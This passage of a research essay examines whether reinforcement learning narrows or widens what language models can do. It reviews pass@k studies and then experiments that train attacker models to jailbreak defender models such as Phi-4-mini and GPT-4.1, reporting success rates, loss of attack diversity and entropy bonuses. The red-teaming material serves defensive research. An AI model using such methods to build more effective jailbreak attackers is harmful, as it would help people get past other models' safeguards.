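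The records would be full of familiar methods if attackers had no need for novelty, but also if mode-seeking stopped models from helping with new methods, so the records can't by themselves distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic's data help a little because they reflect what people asked for as well as what they received, but users learn what a model does well and may stop asking for the rest. The better evidence for the third view is that attackers using familiar methods keep succeeding, as the breach figures and the espionage campaign show.

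Those successes are also a somewhat dated guide to current models. Verizon's breach data end in October 2025 and Anthropic's in March 2026, and Verizon cautions that its assessment of AI might soon be obsolete. Guru and colleagues studied misuse of generally available models, but they describe the more restricted Claude Mythos Preview as close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. A model that makes unknown flaws easy to find could change which flaws attackers prefer, even if known ones still work.

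### When the common routes close

Defenders normally deal with common attacks first, so familiar methods should lose value over time and new ones should gain it. But an attacker may only need a method that the particular defender has not prepared for, and that method can be an old one. Phishing may be an example. Many organisations train their staff with simulated emails, and Verizon now finds that attackers increasingly use phone calls and text messages. In 35 simulated campaigns by voice or text, the median success rate was 40% higher than by email. Persuading people over the phone is not new, but it can defeat training designed for email.

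Organisations are slow to close the common routes that software flaws give attackers. Between 60% and 70% of the catalogued flaws that scanners detect are still open a week later, and that proportion has hardly changed in years despite new tools and government pressure. Detections in Verizon's scanning data rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2025, leaving defenders with more to fix than they can handle. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, attackers will have more known routes to use.

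Targets vary widely around this average, though. A criminal looking for any company that will pay a ransom can move on from a well-protected one, but a spy who wants one particular ministry's files cannot. If that ministry installs every fix within days, a known flaw may be useless. New methods are most useful against defenders like this, though the November 2025 campaign shows that even important targets do not always have such good defences.

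### Rare harms and invention

Counting breaches gives a minor theft the same weight as a disaster. Some familiar kinds of attack are very costly. Munera lists a ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that caused £1.9 billion in damage and stopped production for five weeks. But the most severe harms people fear from AI, such as a new biological weapon, are missing from the statistics because they have not happened, and some may require real invention.

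In the earlier example, ordinary attacks cause about 100 units of harm a year. If a catastrophe that depends on a new method would cause 100,000 units and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, its expected harm is 10 units a year. If models that could supply the missing idea raised that chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be 100 units a year, about as much as from all the ordinary attacks. Yet in 999 years out of 1,000 the catastrophe would not happen, and reports of actual misuse from those years would still consist almost entirely of familiar methods.

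## Does reinforcement learning narrow or widen what a model can do?

Reinforcement learning (RL) partly determines whether models could supply the missing idea for a rare catastrophe. Developers now routinely use RL to improve models at mathematics, programming and tool use. It could strengthen an accidental limit on misuse by making a model's typical good answers even more typical, or remove that limit by making rare answers common or teaching the model new methods. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using mathematics problems, where a program can automatically check the final answer and assign the reward.

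### The distribution that RL aims for

RL starts from an existing model, the reference, and usually includes the same penalty as preference training for moving away from it. Write π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of an answer y, r(y) for the reward, and β for the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution q that maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / π_ref(y)]

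The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. They combine into a single sum:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The values of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective leaves

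J(q) = β log Z − β D(q‖π*)

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero when q and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible result of training is π* itself. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this proof to argue that RL with a penalty is best understood as an attempt to match a particular distribution.

Z cancels out when we compare two answers, a and b:

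π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose a problem has two right answers, a typical one that the reference model gives 10% of the time and an unusual one that it gives 0.1% of the time. All its other answers are wrong and get zero reward. The table shows the ideal result of training with β = 0.02.

| | Before RL | Both right answers earn 1.0 | Unusual answer earns 1.1, typical 1.0 | Typical answer earns 1.1, unusual 1.0 |
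|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical right answer | 10% | 99.0% | 40.3% | 99.99% |
| Unusual right answer | 0.1% | 1.0% | 59.7% | 0.007% |
| Wrong answers | 89.9% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

If both answers earn equal rewards, the typical answer remains 100 times as likely as the unusual one. Both become about ten times as likely as before, while wrong answers become less likely. The trained model looks much narrower because 99% of its outputs are now the same, but the unusual answer has become easier to get. The chance of getting it at least once in a hundred attempts rises from 9.5% before training to 63% afterwards.

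A small difference in reward can change which answer is more likely. An extra reward of 0.1 for the unusual answer multiplies its probability relative to the typical one by e⁵, or about 148, which more than makes up for its 100-to-1 disadvantage. An extra reward of β × log 100, or about 0.092, would make the two equally likely. If the typical answer gets the extra 0.1 instead, the unusual one becomes about 15 times rarer than it was before training. A weaker penalty makes the outcome even more sensitive, and at β = 0.001 an extra reward of 0.005 is enough to decide which answer dominates.

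This is why GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse as a consequence of the objective. A model that gives one answer 99% of the time may have learned exactly the distribution its objective specifies, and a better algorithm would only bring it closer to that distribution. Weakening the penalty does not make an unusual answer more likely relative to a typical one that earns the same reward. Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one may not help either, although forward KL is known for being mass-covering.

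### How training can lose a rare answer

The formula assumes that the model can take on any distribution and that training takes every possible answer into account, but real training uses only a sample of answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the most common method, the model attempts each problem several times, often eight. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers that of attempts that scored below it. In the example, eight attempts would include the typical right answer 57% of the time and the unusual one only 0.8% of the time. Later in training, all eight attempts are usually right. When they are, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

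There is a further bias towards common answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the usual objective gives more learning signal to outcomes the model already produces often. In the simplest case, where the model has a separate adjustable score for every answer, one step of training changes each score in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

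The average reward in the example starts at 0.101, so the typical answer's score rises by 0.09 and the unusual answer's by 0.0009. This difference pushes the ratio of their probabilities above 100 to 1, whereas equal rises would have left it unchanged. The penalty counteracts this, though *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* warns that it needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. Some developers leave the penalty out.

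Dymetman uses a tiny model to show how limited flexibility can worsen the loss of diversity. The model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a checker accepts the sequence if the first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. But the model chooses its last digit by looking only at the middle one, so the easiest way to pass is to repeat one digit. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal distribution would have given about 49% to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. The same model could have stayed much closer to that ideal, but only by failing the checker more often. Large language models are far more flexible, and Dymetman presents the argument as a prediction about them rather than a proof.

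In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues observed something similar in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two hard tests barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

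Their explanation is that most of the later training was on problems the model could already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and its true success rate p is 1/8, then 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's answers. One success in eight attempts is only a rough estimate of p, since a problem with p = 0.001 will occasionally produce one too, and 256 attempts would solve that problem only 23% of the time.

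When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. There were no successes to reinforce, so this training could only make the model's wrong answers less likely, leaving more probability for other answers. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from the choice of training problems, which a developer or an attacker can change.

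### When the base model overtakes

The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which found that RL-trained models did better than their base models when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given many. The RL models' reasoning was already within the base models' output distributions. Six popular RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers could add new reasoning patterns.

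The crossover can happen only if training helps on some problems and hurts on others, because on any single problem a higher p gives a better chance at every number of attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with p = 0.2. After RL, it solves eight of them with p = 0.9 and can no longer solve the other two. Its average pass@1 rises from 20% to 72%, but its pass@k can never exceed 80%, while the base model's approaches 100% as k grows. The base model takes the lead at the eighth attempt. A user with one attempt is better off with the RL model, but an attacker who can make and check hundreds of attempts might do better with the base model.

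Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a crossover of this kind in Qwen3-14B. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points on 30 mathematics problems, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed. Verma concluded that RL sharpens what a model can do without expanding it, and so cancelled a longer training run. However, the fall in pass@64 amounts to one problem, from 20 solved to 19. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time, so one problem could easily go from solved to unsolved without any change in the model. Verma describes the result as decisive only for that training setup.

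In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) picked 29 school-level word problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. When the original model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. The correct answers were not rare, since its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5% and it solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts. The experiment shows that RL often fixes problems the model was close to solving, but it gives little information about answers that the model would produce once in a thousand attempts.

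In another small model, Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain from RL came from learning to put answers in a format the checker could read. Strengthening a few of the model's internal signals, mostly for layout and separate reasoning steps, produced about the same improvement without RL. But after 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning.

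In the broadest test, *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published RL models with the models they started from. The starting models could all reason at length already, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. Yang separated the gains into finishing an answer before the token limit, being right more reliably, and what Yang calls reach, which is success on problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. To allow for luck, Yang subtracted the starting model's successes on problems that the RL model had finished eight times and got wrong every time.

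Reach, meaning success on problems the starting model had not solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new after Yang took more samples or read the solutions. Under tight token limits, most of the change came from finishing within the limit. On problems where the RL models had done better with about 4,000 tokens, the starting models' score rose from 44% to 80% with 64,000 tokens, above the RL models' 68%. Testing a problem with only eight attempts makes it easy to count as new, so finding so little reach is stronger evidence for sharpening than either of the smaller experiments.

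*Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes another way RL can look more powerful than it is. Some models have one prompt format that encourages step-by-step reasoning and another that suppresses it. In a mathematics run of 100 training steps, RL greatly improved results in the format that suppressed reasoning, even when the model had many attempts at each problem. But the trained model did not solve more problems overall than the original model could when allowed to reason.

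### The case that RL widens

Much of the case that reinforcement learning widens what a model can do rests on prolonged training. ProRL, a method published in 2025, trains for many more steps on a broad mix of tasks and from time to time replaces the reference model with the current one. Its developers reported lasting gains in pass@k, and Verma names the method as the main possibility left untested.

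In the ideal formula, resetting the reference does not favour unusual answers. Two rounds of training with a reset in between give a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/β), the same as a single round with β halved. Correct answers with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities. The formula leaves out that a network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem can change its answers to another. If prolonged training does widen what a model can do, this is the likely reason.

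Yang's comparison included a later version of ProRL. On physics problems, under the 8,000-token limit used in its training, its entire gain came from finishing within the limit. Yang tested only eight attempts per problem and only physics, which was a small part of most of these models' training, so the result does not rule out wider gains elsewhere. But it shows that a model can score higher after prolonged training without having learned to solve anything new.

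The effect of RL may also depend on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a model that was still in pretraining, and the model's success rate on school-level problems rose with both one attempt and 32. When the same model first had supervised tuning on example solutions, RL only sharpened it. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning can remove much of the variety in a model's outputs before RL begins.

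#### Agents that can search

On mathematics problems, a model can usually reason but not look anything up. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need a different test, because some tasks have steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first identify the director. An agent that can search only once per attempt cannot look up both facts, however many attempts it makes.

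They therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can include up to T rounds of interaction. They estimate it the same way as ordinary pass@k, once for each value of T.

The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter chat model with RL and another to imitate worked examples, using the same 200 questions for both. The table gives the number of problems out of 100 that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each version could use up to five rounds of searching on the last two kinds of task.

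| Task | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the result was the opposite of Yue and colleagues'. The original model was slightly ahead on a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the RL model overtook it at about four attempts. RL also preserved variety. In 64 attempts at a question, the original model used an average of 40 different sequences of searches, the RL model 46 and the imitation model 15.

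The net gain of four problems comes from five that only the RL model solved and one that only the original model solved. If each of those six problems had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The comparison between RL and imitation is more convincing, because only the RL model solved nine problems and only the imitation model solved one, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The experiment therefore supports RL over imitation for preserving the range of problems an agent can solve, but it is weak evidence that RL widened that range.

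Zhai and colleagues call the mechanism "reweighting". They think RL shifted probability towards search strategies the model already had and that more often led to a right answer. Most of the difference they detected was in how the RL model reasoned about the pages it found, and it needed no more rounds of searching than before RL.

#### "Never" and "not in 64 tries"

Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. Sampling cannot show that the original model could never solve a problem. If all of n independent attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is above zero for every n.

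| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

A model that solves a problem once in 30 attempts on average may still fail it 64 times in a row. The same uncertainty affects Chen and colleagues' evidence that RL made some problems solvable. They counted a problem as unsolvable if the model had failed it 256 times. After RL, the model solved some of these problems but stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to luck.

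If RL can cut the number of attempts needed to get an answer from a million to ten, that would matter as much to an attacker as creating the answer from nothing. A base model leaves some probability on almost every output, so whether it could never produce a given answer may not be the right question.

#### Shortcuts made from familiar steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe tested this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (July 2026). They trained a small model from scratch on an invented language, so they knew everything it had seen. The task is to shrink a string of letters to a single letter. For example, one rule might shrink "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps like these, but a model could in principle learn the shortcut from "bae" straight to "a".

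Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at the single steps and later combined them into shortcuts, which it reused on other problems.

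Training the model on its own successful answers worked less well than GRPO. A successful answer can contain invalid steps that did no harm, and the model learns to copy those too. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. The model trained only on successes tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

Whether RL produced these shortcuts depended on the pretraining data. When that data rarely showed several shrinking steps in a row, the model never learned the shortcuts reliably. Adding more shrinking steps helped only when they came in sequence.

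Abdulsalam and colleagues then gave an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, a similar task of simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time. It then solved 39 of the 40 circuits short enough for this method, but hardly any longer ones in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, the model also correctly applied a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and the training had never required.

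This is the best evidence that RL can widen what a model does in practice, but it is limited. The problems were hard only because of the token limit, and the starting model might have solved them in small steps if it had been allowed more tokens. The initial training in removing one part at a time may also have made shortcuts rarer. Still, RL took a combination of familiar steps that had hardly ever appeared in more than a thousand attempts and made it common. Such combinations can matter for security, as they did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

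#### A few different choices

If RL only made the base model's likely answers more likely, sampling more sharply from the base model should bring the same benefit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using a sampling method that favours whole answers with high probability. The method brought no consistent improvement, while RL raised the same model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

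In a second experiment, also reported in October 2026, the base model wrote the answers, but the RL model supplied the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, and pass@1 rose to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model always did, was enough to raise pass@1 to 13.2%. When the base model began that way and also used its own top choice at the points of disagreement, pass@1 reached only 14.7%. The RL model had therefore learned to make some useful choices that the base model did not prefer, although the base model might still have made them occasionally.

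The combination also kept more variety than the RL model alone. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. It is slow because both models have to run at every step, but anyone with the weights of an open model from before and after RL could use it to recover some of the variety that RL removed, without further training.

### When the unusual answer wins

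These experiments mostly used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models. In the models tested so far, RL on problems with a familiar solution mainly makes that solution more reliable. RL most clearly widened what a model could do when the token limit prevented the familiar solution from earning the reward.

The formula explains the difference, and it also applies to attacks. Suppose a successful attack earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, so a method's average reward is its success rate. If a typical method and an unusual one both work every time against an unprotected target, RL keeps the typical one 100 times as common. If the typical method works 60% of the time and the unusual one 70%, the difference in average reward is again 0.1, and with β = 0.02 the unusual method ends up with about 60% of their combined probability.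 If the defender completely blocks the typical method, the unusual one ends up with nearly all of it.

A good defence can lead RL to favour unusual attacks, which makes RL more dangerous in adversarial tasks than its effect on ordinary mathematics problems might suggest. Objectives that reward variety could strengthen this tendency. Researchers have begun to train attacking models with RL.

All of this requires the model to produce the unusual method at least once during training. If the chance per attempt is p = 0.001, eight attempts in each of 20 passes, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, would include the method about 15% of the time. At one in a million, the chance would be about 0.016%. An attacker can improve these odds by making more attempts, or by starting with easier targets, where the model can learn parts of the method, as Abdulsalam and colleagues' models learned single steps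 before shortcuts. But each attempt needs a reward, and an attacker who can measure success only by attacking a real target may be detected long before the model finds anything unusual.

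## Does training for diversity keep attackers varied?

In red teaming, people or another model probe a system for failures so that its developers can fix them before somebody else finds them. Developers can attack their own models as often as they like without alerting anyone, and a trained attacking model can write thousands of attacks on one target. Researchers can then measure how often the attacks succeed and how much they differ, which provides the most direct evidence on variety in an adversarial task.

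### More success, less variety

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used RL to train a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to attack Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, in three separate runs. For each of 96 harmful requests from a public test set, the attacker wrote 16 messages meant to make the defender comply, and a third model judged whether each one had worked. A successful attack earned a reward of 1 and a failed one earned 0, with no bonus for originality. After every two updates to the attacker, Tava trained the defender to refuse some of the attacks that had worked, for a total of 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates per run.

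To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks after each update for each of 26 requests outside its training set. An embedding model, which turns the meaning of a text into a list of numbers, gave the distance between any two attacks (one minus their similarity). Let d_b(u) be the average distance between pairs of attacks on request b after u updates. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is then

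ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

The untrained attacker has an ADR of 1 by definition. If the average distance falls from 0.20 to 0.15 on every request, ADR is 0.75. The table shows the final results of the three runs.

| After 24 attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR among attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First attack succeeds (before training) | 85% (4%) | 58% (0%) | 77% (0%) |
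| Largest share of successes from one kind of attack | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Variety fell by 37% to 39%, while first-attempt success rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The share of requests on which the attackers succeeded within eight attempts rose from between 15% and 23% to 100%, so a more varied attacker could not have done better on this measure. In some of the mathematics experiments, by contrast, narrowing left a model worse than its base model when both had many attempts.

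In two runs, variety first rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, before declining. The third run started at about 1 and then fell. An attacker can become much more successful before its attacks become less varied than they were at the start. After eight updates, first-attempt success in the first run had risen from 4% to 42%, and its ADR was still 1.08.

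Part of the measured decline comes from the attacks getting longer. They grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks tended to be closer together even before training. Comparing attacks of similar length raised ADR to about 0.7, which is still a clear loss. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%, so most attacks were still not near-copies of each other.

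ADR also can't show how many different strategies an attacker uses. Tava automatically sorted the successful attacks into seven broad kinds. The first and third runs had the same ADR, but by the end, one kind accounted for 79% of successes in the first run, while no kind accounted for more than 32% in the third. A defender who could block each attacker's most common kind of attack would have stopped most of the first attacker's successes but less than a third of the other's.

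Tava stopped training after seeing that variety had fallen below a preset threshold in all three runs. Stopping at such a point tends to exaggerate an effect, so the exact figures may overstate the decline. However, variety had already been falling for many updates, and the results were very similar across the three runs.

### Why the attackers narrowed

The defender's training could have caused the narrowing. If the defender learned to refuse most kinds of attack, only a few would still have worked. The reward could also have caused the narrowing on its own, by favouring similar attacks from the start.

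To separate these explanations, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) repeated the experiment in three versions. One trained both models as before, one never updated the defender, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which makes each update smaller.

| | Both models trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
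| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of attacks that succeed, after 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Share of attacks that succeed, after 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

In this experiment, the attacker facing a frozen defender lost variety about six updates sooner than the one facing a defender that kept learning. After 24 updates, the two attackers were about equally narrow. The defender's training therefore delayed the narrowing and does not appear to have caused it. Smaller updates also delayed the narrowing, partly because the attacker took longer to become successful.

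The reward is a more likely cause. In all 72 attacker updates from the three earlier runs, including the first, the successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks. In the new runs, they were 70% to 93% as varied as the full set. An attack that resembled an earlier success was also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks on the same request, at least during the first 12 updates. This advantage was about the same whether or not the defender had just changed. Training that raises the probability of successful attacks will therefore tend to concentrate on a narrow group of attacks.

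However, discarding failed attacks explains only part of the decline. The frozen defender always gives the same answer to the same message, so each attack always earns the same reward. Ideally, RL would then remove the failed attacks and keep the successful ones in their original proportions, leaving the attacker about as varied as the untrained attacker's successes. Against this defender, successful attacks were 79% to 92% as varied as all attacks during the first 12 updates, but the attacker ended with only 52% of its original variety. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of requests and the first leaves out requests with fewer than two successes, but it suggests that much of the lost variety was in attacks that worked.

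Small samples can cause that kind of loss. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated a model with 300 possible answers, including two groups of right answers that earned the same reward. Even when the two groups began equally likely, chance differences in the samples gradually pushed the model towards one of them. They then ran 900 simulations, some with groups of unequal size. In 92% of them, one group became so rare that the model would on average produce it less than once per round of sampling. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered within the next 200 updates.

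Tava's attackers also settled on a pattern. Late in training, between 83% and 88% of the attacks from the attacker trained alongside its defender began with the same four words. Its other attacks still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for those with the common opening. A measure based on shared three-word phrases barely detected this convergence, because most of the wording still differed between attacks.

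The second study ran each version only once, and early results varied a lot. Two of the versions were identical until the defender's first update, yet their ADR differed by 0.16 at that point. The contrast between 0.496 with a frozen defender and 0.891 with a learning one probably also exaggerates the effect of freezing. At the same stage, the three earlier runs with a learning defender had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, which puts them above the frozen-defender run by only about half as much.

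Both studies used a single embedding model to measure variety and a single judge to decide which attacks worked, and no person checked the results. If the judge too readily counted one kind of attack as successful, the attacker may have learned partly to produce attacks the judge would accept, whether or not they worked. The defender was also trained lightly, on at most 96 examples per update. A defender that adapted faster might have forced the attacker to change its methods.

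### Rewarding variety

If rewarding only success causes the narrowing, a different reward might prevent it. Researchers have tried several remedies, mostly on mathematics, puzzles and ordinary chat.

#### Equal chances for good answers

RL normally leaves equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, it takes the good answer that the reference model finds most probable as an anchor, z, and sets the reward of every good answer y to

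r̄(y) = r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

In the earlier example, where the typical answer is 100 times as likely as the unusual one and β is 0.02, this gives the unusual answer the bonus of 0.092 it needs to become equally likely. The method needs no separate measure of variety, because the reference model's probabilities determine the bonus.

In a simple test, a 3-billion-parameter model earned a reward for writing either 1 or 2. With ordinary RL, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers in all but one run, usually 1, which the original model was already more likely to write. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to write both about equally often.

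The gains on open-ended requests were smaller. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer after training with one version of MARA, compared with 3.96 after GRPO and 4.01 before any RL. The difference between MARA and GRPO is a little under two standard errors if the two figures are independent. MARA's answers also scored higher for quality than GRPO's (1.60 against 1.32) on a scoring model not used in training. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore describe the method as improving diversity without any loss of quality.

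But another measure, the average difference in meaning between answers, was 0.193 with both methods, below the original model's 0.220. MARA's formula may explain this, because it treats every text as a separate answer, so a rare wording of a common idea earns a bonus just as a rare idea does. Similarly, in tests on designing drug molecules, MARA found slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they did not cover a wider range of broad structural types.

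#### Matching a distribution

Li and colleagues, who blame the collapse on reverse KL, add a second goal to GRPO. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), gives each attempt in a group a target share that depends on its reward:

p(yᵢ) = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σ exp(rⱼ/α)

The sum runs over the group, and α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. With two successes worth 1, two failures worth 0 and α = 1, each success has a target of 37% and each failure 13%. Training penalises the model when its relative preferences among the four attempts, adjusted for length, differ from these targets. This penalty discourages the model from favouring one success over the other, and the ordinary reward still discourages failures.

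Li and colleagues tested DMPO on puzzles with many valid solutions of different quality, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. They scored each solution relative to one from a conventional solver, and gave invalid solutions zero. DMPO averaged 43.9% on text puzzles and 43.1% on puzzles with pictures, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. Better exploration during training may explain the higher quality. But these scores do not measure variety, and the DMPO model's next-token choices were less spread out than the GRPO model's. An attacker trained with DMPO might therefore find better attacks but still repeat them.

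#### Other divergences and replay

Another approach changes the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the usual penalty, reverse KL, with one that penalises a model for abandoning parts of the original distribution. On problems the original model already solves reliably, their method, DPH-RL, keeps training the model on answers collected before RL began. *SAGE* (2026) warns that weakening or replacing the usual penalty can increase coverage but often makes training unstable or reduces single-attempt accuracy.

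Li, Galhotra and Cardie based their remedy, targeted adaptive replay, on their simulation. A bonus for an answer has no effect once the answer is too rare to appear in the samples. They therefore collected 128 answers to each training problem from the original model and stored up to three correct ones that differed as much as possible. During RL, the method retrains the model on a stored answer only if that answer's probability has fallen below its original level, and it applies a stronger correction when the fall is larger.

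They compared it with several alternatives on six sets of math problems. The table shows the averages for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Variety is the average difference in meaning between eight answers to the same problem.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.076 |
| GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.055 |
| DPH-RL | 38.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 |
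| Entropy bonus for correct answers | 38.5% | 59.1% | 0.074 |
| Reward for differing from the group | 33.0% | 56.4% | 0.206 |
| Targeted adaptive replay | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.064 |

Adaptive replay had the best accuracy and recovered a little over 40% of the variety that GRPO had lost. DPH-RL recovered about a third and slightly improved single-attempt accuracy, but its success rate within eight attempts fell. That drop is a poor result for a method meant to preserve alternatives, although its developers did not run this test and might have tuned it better.

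Rewarding difference directly produced by far the most variety but the lowest accuracy, below that of the original model. The entropy bonus, which rewards less certain token choices, preserved nearly all the original variety at this size. In a model a third as large, it reduced pass@1 from 20.9% to 5.3%. The smaller model's variety score more than doubled, presumably because wrong answers can differ in many more ways than right ones, so a high score is of little use unless the answers are also correct.

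These remedies mostly preserve the outputs the starting model can already produce, or make them more equally likely. Adaptive replay, for example, cannot store a correct answer that never appeared in the 128 samples. Such methods could keep an attacker's known alternatives available without necessarily adding new ones.

### An entropy bonus for an attacker

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) tested two ways of keeping an attacker model's attacks varied. The researchers trained three copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 200 steps against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One copy was trained with neither method. Another received an entropy bonus on the first five tokens of each attack, which the researchers thought determined its strategy. The third used a method that rebalances each update to keep entropy steady. Each copy then wrote eight attacks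 for every request in a test set.

| | No protection | Entropy bonus | Steady entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average difference in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The entropy bonus reduced the overlap in wording between attacks by more than a quarter but increased their difference in meaning by only about an eighth. It also lowered the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that most of the added variety was superficial and that the attacker still relied on a narrow set of strategies. Keeping entropy steady had almost no effect on the success rate or the difference in meaning.

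The bonus was also hard to tune. When the researchers raised its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15, entropy grew out of control and the attacks became incoherent, like text sampled at a very high temperature.

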